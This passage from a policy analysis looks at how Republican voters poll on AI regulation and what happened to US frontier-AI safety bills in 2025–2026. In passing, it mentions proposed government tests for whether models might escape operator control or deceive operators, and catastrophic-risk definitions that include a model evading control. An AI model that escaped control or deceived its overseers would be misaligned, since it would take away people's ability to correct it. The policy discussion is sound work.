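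Other questions produce larger majorities. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) asked Georgia voters whether the government should do more to regulate AI or whether companies should regulate themselves. Navigator Research, which published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is a progressive group that tests political messages. In a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group focused on technology and national security, respondents chose between keeping rules for "AI safety and data security" and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall note in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

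AI safety advocates commissioned several of the highest figures. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* reports that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, found very broad Republican support for "guardrails". The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that AIPI found support 13 points lower for a "formal review process" for AI models. Both reports give a sample of 1,007 likely voters, so the figures probably come from one survey in which support fell as the proposal became more specific. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had lobbied against the moratorium, hired Morning Consult to poll only Republicans. The testing question in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) began with a statement that Trump was considering the plan.

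| Poll | Date and sample | Position | Republicans who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb. 17–Mar. 20, 2026; 1,330 adults | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 53% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | Oct. 9–13, 2026; 2,545 adults | Federal government is not doing enough | 54% |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | Oct. 7–15, 2026; 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Government should do more, instead of companies regulating themselves | 61% |
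| Navigator Research (progressive) | October 2026; national | More regulation of AI | 61% |
| AIPI, an advocate (Fort Worth Star-Telegram) | June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | A "formal review process" | 64% |
| ARI, an advocate | May 8–10, 2026; 750 Republican voters | Trump's possible plan for government tests before release | 76% |
| AIPI, an advocate (Tech.co) | Probably the same survey as AIPI's above | Regulatory guardrails | 77% |
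| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | 2025; national adults | Keep safety and security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 79% |

Question wording can't explain all of the 26-point gap between the top and bottom rows, because the samples also differ. But the plainest questions produced the lowest figures, and those figures are the safest guide to how many Republicans would notice and welcome a new law.

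Support also depends on what people must give up. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), published in May, found that only 13% of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out of AI. About three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out, and Sacks might accept the second option. POLITICO also asked them to choose between safe AI, even if China developed faster, and beating China with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety. Among Trump's voters overall, the share choosing safety was therefore at least 25 points below Gallup's figure for Republicans.

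Mentioning China is not enough to produce this result. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose caution, including majorities in every group. But Fox did not describe the careful option as letting China catch up. Republicans are also wary of acting jointly with other governments. In a May 2026 survey of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found an almost even split on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. But six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently, which makes them less likely to support Miller's treaty.

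### Polls on the moratorium

The best-known poll on the moratorium came from the Institute for Family Studies, which opposed it. On June 18, 2025, the institute and YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. Trump voters opposed it by a margin of more than 20 points, though they were more likely than Harris voters to be unsure. Common Sense Media, which also fought the moratorium, had released a poll with a similar message three weeks earlier.

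The Institute for Family Studies asked again that November, when Republicans were trying to put preemption into a military spending bill. Its *Poll* reports 57% opposed and 19% in favor, so neither the new bill nor the absence of a ten-year limit made much difference to the results.

Neither question offered voters a federal standard in exchange. When POLITICO asked Trump voters who should set the rules for AI, 59% said the federal government and 24% the states, so both sides of the preemption fight can cite a poll of Trump voters. The answers are compatible, because a voter may want Washington to write the rules and still object to stopping the states before it has done so. Blackburn held that position in the Senate.

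### Where extinction ranks

Belief in an AI catastrophe is harder to measure because the results depend so much on the wording. In April 2025, 56% of Americans told academic pollsters that they worried AI would threaten the future of humanity, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. A year later, Jain (2026) reported in *NEW POLL* that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Someone who expects mass unemployment and lonely children, but not extinction, could fairly say that AI threatens humanity's future.

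The ABC poll of October 2026 gives the clearest comparison by party. Ipsos asked people to judge several possible consequences of AI separately, and these shares called each one a "high risk":

| Consequence | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority |
| AI eliminates many jobs | 65% | Majority | Majority |
| People can no longer make decisions without AI | 62% | 55% | 68% |
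| Economic inequality grows | 54% | 36% | 66% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 24% | 40% |

In the same poll, 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for society and 54% wanted more federal regulation. Even if that 54% included every Republican who saw a high risk of extinction, more than half of the group, or 30% of all Republicans, did not see a high risk. The margin of error for Republicans alone is larger than the two points for the whole sample, but not large enough to change the order of hacking and extinction.

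The 24% may understate how many Republicans would support precautions against extinction. Ipsos asked about "high" risk, and a voter who put the chance at 5%, at the low end of AI researchers' estimates, might well choose a lower category. The same voter could still want someone to test the models, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The institute campaigns for such a pause and its summary has no breakdown by party, but the figure is far higher than the share who expect extinction.

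Hacking topped the list, and a large cyberattack is a common example of catastrophic risk, but some of those respondents were probably thinking of stolen bank details and others of a dead power grid. In ARI's poll, 43% of Republicans were very concerned and 40% somewhat concerned that adversaries, terrorists, criminals or hostile governments would use advanced AI to do serious harm to Americans. The 83% total is inflated, because few people would tell a pollster that terrorists don't worry them. But it suggests that Republicans worry more readily about bad people with powerful AI than about AI that turns on everyone. Testing AI models for weapons and hacking skills, which the Trump administration kept, directly addresses the worry about bad people.

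AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults, including most Republicans, thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, about as many as wanted it to protect workers. Respondents did not have to choose between these priorities or think that loss of control was likely. When voters did have to choose, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, they leaned toward economic disruption as the greater worry. Even the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last, after job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

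Republicans also worry about data centers near their homes. In the ABC poll, 58% opposed having one in their own community, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Kremer was responding to her audience's concerns when she shifted her focus from chatbots to data centers.

Voters can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without deciding their vote on it. In Jain's survey, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues.

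### How framing and party cues change the answers

An experiment that gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question could show whether Republicans would judge the same AI safety law differently if Trump backed it or if critics called it censorship, which ordinary polls can't do. There is little evidence of this kind on AI, and most of it is indirect.

The closest experiment on party cues is about taxes. Particle's *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a poll in which POLITICO and the pollster Public First randomly varied who endorsed a bill. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 more a month in taxes for a bill that Trump backed. His endorsement moved his supporters more than endorsements from other Republican lawmakers did, by some measures more than twice as much, and Democratic endorsements hardly moved them. If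 endorsements work the same way on AI, Hawley's support for a testing law would sway Republicans much less than Trump's would, and Trump's opposition could turn many of them against it. ARI's poll can't settle this because every respondent heard Trump's name, which left no comparison group.

On national security, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people twice whether they preferred rapid AI development or limits. After they considered China becoming the world leader in AI, the share choosing rapid development rose 14 points to 33%, while half still preferred limits. The true effect may be smaller, because people who are asked a question again after hearing one side's argument can guess what the pollster is looking for. The poll also predates the events of 2025 and 2026.

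None of these surveys tested how voters respond when AI safety law is framed as censorship. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of Germans and Americans, began with the hypothesis that Republicans would oppose moderation of AI output to reduce bias but might accept it for safety. Decoupling depends on a similar distinction, but the hypothesis alone is not evidence that Republicans make it. The study also concerned limits on what AI produces, which give Republicans more reason to suspect censorship than audits do.

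The evidence on child protection and corporate power comes from a comparison of messages. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Hawley than with one by Andreessen. The statements differ in content as well as tone, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one frame. The institute also shares much of Hawley's outlook.

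A larger study suggests that ideology may matter less than these partisan fights imply. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that seeing AI as a high risk predicted support for regulating it, while political ideology and trust in government did not. Its experiment varied the features of possible regulations but not which politicians backed them, so it can't rule out that Trump influences support. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a randomized experiment registered for August to November 2026, comes closer to testing this by prompting participants to think about different parts of their identity before they judge AI's consequences. Its policy questions cover inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, but not loss of control of AI.

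Pew's questions about trust are more directly relevant to Sacks's warning about future regulators. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, found that Democrats had become the more skeptical party about the American government's ability to regulate AI. Republican confidence may therefore fall once a Democrat runs the executive branch, regardless of how the law treats speech.

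Republican voters might have more confidence in an outside examiner than in a government regulator. In Gallup's survey, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, and 48% wanted the government to do it. Navigator found that people trusted independent experts most to regulate AI. Neither result is broken down by party, but both suggest more public support for independent audits than for a federal licensing office.

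## Whether bills that leave speech alone win Republican support

Polls do not show how Republicans would judge an AI safety law with and without the charge of censorship, but their response to actual bills offers rougher evidence. If speech rules were the main thing putting Republicans off, a bill confined to catastrophic harm should attract Republican sponsors and votes, and its opponents should object on grounds other than censorship. Several bills since the summer of 2025 come close to that description, although none fits it perfectly.

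### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley introduced the most ambitious of these bills on September 29, 2025, with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, test any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, with no exemption for small companies.

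A covered developer would have to take part in the testing program and hand over whatever the department requested, which could include the model's code, training data and weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the finished model). Nobody could release a system, even as a free download, without meeting these requirements, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

The department would run classified tests in which teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers try to get around a model's safeguards. The department would look for signs that a system might escape its operators' control, deceive them, threaten critical infrastructure, or become a weapon for a foreign adversary or terrorist group.

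However, the department could not block a model for failing. Unless Congress acted, a developer that had taken part and supplied the documents could still release it. The bill therefore gives the department less power than the approval authority Bannon's letter requested, though perhaps only temporarily. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements. The department would also have to draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

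The bill has no rule about opinions, misinformation or bias, but its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The labor clause fits Hawley's worries about jobs. The phrase about civil liberties could reopen arguments over speech, since a Democratic energy secretary could apply it to biased hiring software and a Republican one to a left-leaning chatbot, and either could ask for the training data. Hawley and Blumenthal would have answered Sacks better by adding a sentence that barred examiners from assessing a model's opinions.

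In November 2025, Hawley's bill had one Democratic cosponsor and no Republican ones, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics. Blackburn, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had all fought the moratorium a few months earlier, but none of them had signed on. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows that by June 2026 the bill had not moved since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Cruz chairs that committee, which may well explain why it held no vote, but not why the bill lacked Republican cosponsors, since senators can sign on without the chairman's consent.

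Two months is a short time to collect cosponsors, though, and the bill's requirements are demanding. A Republican senator who would accept published safety plans might still refuse to make companies give the government their most valuable trade secrets. An independent blogger on security regulation raised this senator's probable objection in Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025). He wrote that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate, but that the demand for information and the penalty behind it amount to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. He also noted that the bill provides no new money. The required plan for licensing supports his prediction, which he made without mentioning censorship.

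### Utah's HB 286

The Utah bill was much lighter and had a better chance, since Republicans control the state and a Republican wrote it. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who had worked in sales at Google, introduced it in January 2026. His announcement, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, claimed that 90% of Utah voters supported it. Few of them can have known what was in the bill, which had only just become public, so the figure is better evidence of support for the general idea than for this version.

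The substitute text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) defines a catastrophic loss as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to such a loss in a single incident. It could do so by helping to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes information available in a similar form elsewhere, so a developer would not have to treat the contents of a chemistry textbook as a catastrophic risk.

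The heaviest duties fell on companies with a model above the 10^26 threshold and at least $500 million in annual revenue:

- Publish a public safety plan and follow it. The plan had to explain how the company measures dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights from theft.
- Publish a summary of its risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model.
- Report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and tell the authorities within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
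- Report to that office every three months on risks from models the company used internally.

The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. It let the state office arrange alternative ways to comply if the federal government adopted equivalent or stricter reporting rules, which partly addressed the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

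HB 286 also required a company to publish a child protection plan if its chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. The plan had to address chatbot behavior that, in a human being, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Because this part concerned what chatbots do, the bill is not a pure test of decoupling, though it did not touch adults' political speech. Republican legislatures also make an exception for children, as had Trump's executive order of December 2025, which listed child safety among the matters it would not override.

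On January 27 a Utah House committee endorsed the substitute by eight votes to none, with two members absent or not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). Axios reported on February 15 that White House officials had held several conversations with Fiefia over the previous two weeks, urging him to drop the bill. Its source said that the officials proposed no changes, and that one official had made clear there was "nothing Fiefia can do" to satisfy him.

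The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, states that the administration is "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gives no reason and does not mention speech. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER (2026), a Salt Lake City public radio station, asked. The objection is strange because the bill is about bioweapons and cyberattacks and lets companies redact whatever might harm national security. The officials may have thought that any duty imposed by a state would slow American companies in the race with China, though nobody said so publicly.

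### How HB 286 died

HB 286 never left the Utah House, according to the legislative record, though Broadband Breakfast and other outlets reported that it died in the Senate after the memo. The House "circled" the bill on February 5, meaning it set the bill aside without taking it off the calendar, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, which tracks each action on the bill. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on March 3 and struck its enacting clause on March 6, the last day of the session.

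The House set the bill aside a week before the White House wrote its memo. Utah Public Radio (2026) instead reported that the memo came a few days before the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside. The order affects how much blame the memo deserves, but it does not clear the White House, because the private conversations Axios described probably began around the start of February. The memo may have kept the bill from coming back. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, who supported the bill, said the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz told Utah Public Radio that he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the subject. Fiefia later said he had withdrawn the bill, which a sponsor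 might do after seeing that no vote was coming.

In January, several of Utah's AI policy experts already feared that Fiefia's proposals would stifle progress and bring the state into conflict with Trump, according to KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026). Cost to the state is a poor explanation for the opposition, because the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) estimated it at $208,000 a year plus $54,800 in startup costs.

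Bills also fail in Utah without a White House memo against them. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reported that HB 438, a companion-chatbot bill in the same session, passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate. Nearly all of Utah's House Republicans voted for a bill about what chatbots say to children, while their leaders never put the frontier bill to a vote. If dislike of speech rules decided Republican votes on AI, the chatbot bill should have had more trouble in the House than the frontier bill.

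### What conservatives said about HB 286

Sacks has objected to state AI laws because of compliance costs and free speech, according to PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026). Conservative critics of Fiefia's Utah bill had to object on other grounds. Conservative Ladies of America, an activist group that dislikes federal control of AI, also distrusted the bill. Its *Why the White House Wants Utah's AI Transparency Bill Dead* warned that the bill would lead toward digital identity cards, because a company cannot protect children without checking everyone's age or detect dangerous misuse without recording who does what. It also complained that the bill's terms were vague.

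HB 286 doesn't require age checks or logs of users, but a nervous company could well adopt both to comply. Spitfire News, on the left, had raised the same problem with Florida's chatbot bill. The complaint about vagueness is weaker. The group's example was "critical safety incident", which the bill defines in detail, although the courts would have had to settle much of what "severe emotional distress" meant.

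Other conservatives defended the bill. A vice president of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) that the bill created no new agency, did not dictate how companies design their models, and gave trial lawyers no general right to sue. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) argued that the White House had told Trump's voters it needed to override the states because of "woke" rules in places like Colorado, yet the first state to come under serious pressure was Utah, over a Republican's bill. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* accused Sacks of contradicting his stated goals.

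In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon bills on "risks at leading AI labs". They called state action "fully consistent with conservative principles". The letter is some of the most direct evidence that Republican officeholders will explicitly defend regulation of frontier AI. But the signers made up only a little over 1% of the roughly 4,000 Republicans in state legislatures, and the letter also covered children's safety and states' powers. One signer, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was rewriting a bill to deny AI legal personhood. He told Axios that he would talk to the White House at some point, but only once his bill was ready.

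Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, a Republican, also sided against the White House. In September 2026 he asked Congress to require safety reports and protect whistleblowers (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Both measures were among the main parts of HB 286.

### Florida and Colorado

Florida's AI Bill of Rights deals mainly with content, through parental control over children's chatbots. The state Senate passed it in March 2026 with Governor DeSantis's backing, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it to the floor because he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. Florida and Utah tried to regulate different things but met the same obstacle within weeks of each other, which suggests that the administration objected mainly to states acting at all.

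Colorado's 2024 AI discrimination act comes closest to the opposite design. It had no provisions on catastrophic risk and many that conservatives regarded as ideological. Democrats wrote it, and it was the only state law named in Trump's December order. By the administration's reasoning, it was the law that most deserved the charge of mixing safety with "woke" rules.

But Colorado's legislature replaced the act with a milder law in May 2026 in large part because of its cost, which the governor had complained about. Other states also retreated from broad AI laws, including those on bias. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, attributes this to governors who thought the laws too onerous for the industry. Colorado therefore gave up the part that conservatives called ideological largely for reasons other than ideology. The federal campaign continued, and two months later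 the Federal Trade Commission proposed its statement that federal law implicitly overrides acts like Colorado's, perhaps with other states in mind.

### The Great American AI Act

In Congress, some Republicans were willing to sponsor catastrophic-risk rules as long as the same bill restricted state AI laws. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana backed it, along with two more Democrats, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

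Its safety rules closely resembled those in Utah's bill and in several respects went further:

| | Utah HB 286 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Scale of a catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
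| Safety plan | Published and followed | Published and followed |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same |
| Outside checks | Company describes how it uses third parties | Licensed auditors every six months, with full access |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Effect on other states' laws | None | Three-year freeze on laws about how developers build models |

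Three House Republicans had backed heavier duties than those in the Utah bill that the White House had called unfixable four months earlier. Neither bill regulated adults' speech, so speech does not explain the difference. The federal draft gave companies one set of rules and stopped the states from writing others, which Republicans who dislike a patchwork of state laws could count as a gain.

The freeze would apply to state laws on how developers train and build models, but states could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said it would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarking AI content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which critics told Tech Times meant much the same as eliminated. The auditing rules would expire with the freeze after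 three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company could therefore wait out the audits, though state laws on AI development could then apply to it again.

This draft brought speech back in a form that conservatives would like. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that its free speech section ordered a study of jawboning and censorship involving AI companies, with recommendations for legislation. The section would not dictate any model's output. It looks like an attempt to reassure Republicans that new federal power over developers would not be used to control opinion, although a study would protect speech much less than a ban.

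Most of the loud objections came from the left and had nothing to do with censorship. Unions and consumer groups attacked the draft's freeze on state laws. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Two large technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft despite its audits and daily fines.

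The group of opponents that included Republicans was the 203 state lawmakers who wrote on June 16. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court to strike down state measures, a worry Bullock shared. A judge would have to decide where building a model ends and using it begins, and a rule requiring developers to train chatbots not to encourage suicide arguably regulates both.

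### The FRONTIER Act and the move to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The two introduced the catastrophic-risk rules as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where the 2025 moratorium had begun.

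The FRONTIER Act leaves out the research grants and school programs in the larger draft and is among the narrowest federal bills on catastrophic risk. According to Saxena, it keeps the draft's main duties for frontier developers, including published risk plans, incident reports and outside review. Companies that only build on other firms' models would have much lighter duties. Section 9(b) would stop states from adding duties of the same kind, though another clause protects state rules for minors. If the bill had been law in February, Utah could have passed the provisions of HB 286 on children but not those on catastrophic risk.

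At the conference Saxena covered, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. "We need to get Jay [Obernolte]'s legislation done," he said. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December on a package combining the bills.

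The midterms changed the negotiations over the bill. On November 19, with Democrats about to take over the House, Trahan published an outline of a revised version in which Section 9(b) would set a minimum standard that states could exceed. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

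This is the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison, because the bill changed from a ceiling on state law to a floor while its treatment of speech, judging by the outline, stayed the same. Obernolte, its Republican co-author, then hesitated. But Trahan had added new duties at the same time, and he may want time to read the full text, which Broadband Breakfast said she had not released by November 29. She also needs him less now that her party has the new House majority.

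Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Hawley's bill had become law as the year ended. Both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. At a December 1 panel that Keith covered, two of the three speakers, Fiefia and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year. The third, Matt Schruers of CCIA, expected only some movement.

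Republicans remained involved in the issue. In November, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, alongside two Democrats. The caucus has more than two dozen members and plans to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Members do not have to take a position on audits or preemption.

### Blackburn's framework

Blackburn instead drafted a federal framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that combines duties on developers to manage catastrophic risks with protections for children and performers. It would also require regular evaluations of high-risk AI systems for discrimination based on political affiliation.

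That requirement again combines rules on speech with rules on safety, this time in a proposal from the right. To judge whether a system discriminates against conservatives, an evaluator has to decide what a fair answer about a politician or a disputed policy would be. That is close to the power Andreessen and Cruz did not want officials to have. Trump's order against "woke AI" covered only what federal agencies buy, whereas Blackburn's rule would cover private products, so Markey's argument that the government may not correct a chatbot's politics would apply more strongly to her rule.

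Blackburn probably sees this as fair protection for people whom the companies have treated badly. It could help a Republican senator explain a vote for AI regulation, but it would lose Democratic votes that any bill needs. It also makes the catastrophic-risk provisions depend on the outcome of a First Amendment fight. The disclosure rule in Ball's draft would have fewer drawbacks. Blackburn's framework remained a draft in 2026, and she is leaving the Senate for the governor's office, so another Republican would have to take it up.

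### The cases side by side

| Bill | Speech content | Republican sponsors | Main objections | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | No speech rule; "civil liberties" among the risks | Hawley; no Republican cosponsor by November 2025 | De facto regulation; no new money | No action reported after referral to Cruz's committee |
| Utah HB 286 | Chatbots' treatment of minors | Fiefia, McKell | White House: "unfixable"; activists: digital identity checks | Never reached a House floor vote; Fiefia plans to reintroduce it |
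| Florida AI Bill of Rights | Parental control of children's chatbots | Backed by DeSantis | House speaker: Washington should set AI policy | Passed the Senate in March; speaker refused a House vote |
| Colorado act (2024) | Discrimination in decisions; critics call it ideological | None; Democrats wrote it | Cost; "false" results | Replaced in May with a milder law |
| Great American AI Act draft | Study of censorship and jawboning | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | Freeze on state laws; weak safeguards | Split into 11 bills |
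| FRONTIER Act | No speech rule among its main duties | Obernolte, who has not accepted the November changes | States: three-year freeze; industry: a floor would keep the patchwork | Under revision |
| Blackburn's framework | Evaluations for political bias | Blackburn | Someone must judge what is politically fair | Draft |

The cases mostly fit the narrow prediction about censorship. Opponents of the bills about frontier developers complained about federal control, trade secrets, privacy and the patchwork of state laws, and hardly anyone said that a safety plan or an incident report would silence conservatives. But Republican support did not follow. In Utah, it appeared in committee and then stalled. In Washington, D.C., Republicans have so far mainly supported such bills when they also limit state law, as the Senate bill that Cruz helped negotiate in 2026 did.

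### Other causes

Seven bills cannot settle much, especially since no two of them differ only in how they treat speech. Sponsors who wanted Republican votes had already left adult political speech out of their safety bills, so nobody can tell how much worse those bills would have done with a section on misinformation. A link to speech may be a serious obstacle to Republican support that Fiefia and Obernolte avoided before anyone voted. Colorado's act is a poor substitute for that comparison because it imposed costs that even the state's governor disliked.

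Opposition from the president's staff best explains the outcomes in Utah and Florida. In both states, Republicans had approved a bill at an earlier stage, but the House leadership stopped it while expressing sympathy with the White House. In Illinois, Republicans voted for a frontier bill with yearly outside audits, a stricter measure than Fiefia's. They are a small minority in the legislature, so they could not have stopped the bill and had less reason to worry about displeasing Trump. Their votes show that the policy does not repel Republican legislators, but they are weak evidence of what a Republican majority would do.

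Industry's influence is harder to see. Trade groups supported the Great American AI Act when it included a freeze, and CCIA was not among the nine organizations whose praise for the FRONTIER Act Trahan's office published in July. This suggests that companies will accept audits in return for a single national rule, which fits Obernolte's hesitation over a floor. Supporters of HB 286 suspect that technology companies persuaded the White House to oppose the bill, but there is no good public evidence of this, and the administration had committed itself to preemption long before.

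Compliance costs probably matter least for these bills, because the main duties in the Utah and Obernolte bills fall on companies with revenue of $500 million or more, most of which already write safety plans. Cost is a better explanation for Colorado, whose law also covered businesses that use AI to make decisions about people.

Fiefia says he will bring his bill back in the coming session as a state senator, after beating a Republican incumbent in a primary. According to Keith, Utah lawmakers are considering whether to require audits as well, and how to prevent a conflict of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Fiefia told the panel that voters seem to favor mandatory audits but that his colleagues do not want to expand government to provide them. He also sees catastrophic risks as a federal responsibility, which makes it harder for him to explain to the White House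 why Utah should legislate on them first. If the bill reaches a floor vote, Utah's Republicans will have to go on record about frontier developers, which they avoided doing in 2026.

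## How far the populists have moved the White House

While the White House was pressing Utah to drop Fiefia's bill, Bannon, Kremer and other Trump supporters were asking the White House for stricter rules than Fiefia had proposed. The president's AI policy changed several times between late 2025 and December 2026, and the populists claimed credit for some of the changes. But two other pressures grew over the same months, as AI systems became much better at breaking into computers and Republicans approached the November 2026 elections. The timing alone doesn't show which pressure caused which change, so it helps to compare what the White House did with what each pressure would have led it to do.

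### The defense bill of late 2025

In November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and other Republican leaders tried to revive preemption by attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly military policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump called on social media for one federal standard, either in the defense bill or in a separate bill. Many of the moratorium's opponents objected again, including Hawley, Bannon and the Republican governors of Arkansas and Florida. By early December Scalise had conceded that the defense bill was not the place for preemption, and the final text left it out.

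The populists made the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill more painful for Republican leaders, but they probably didn't decide the outcome. Unlike the budget bill, a defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and most Democrats would not accept preemption without strong federal rules in return. Democrats could have blocked it even if every Republican had supported it. The AI break-ins of 2026 had not happened yet, and the midterms were a year away, so neither explains the outcome.

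### How conservative critics changed the December order

Trump turned to an executive order, which needs no votes in Congress. A draft had leaked while the defense bill was still under negotiation. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the White House revised the order after a backlash from Trump's base.

The changes between the leaked draft and the signed order fit that account. The draft attacked California's law on frontier developers as well as Colorado's discrimination act, and dismissed the danger of catastrophe as speculation. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, names only Colorado's act. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also promises a national framework in which "children are protected,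 censorship is prevented, copyrights are respected, and communities are safeguarded". Sacks had spent the days before the signing reassuring conservatives on those four subjects.

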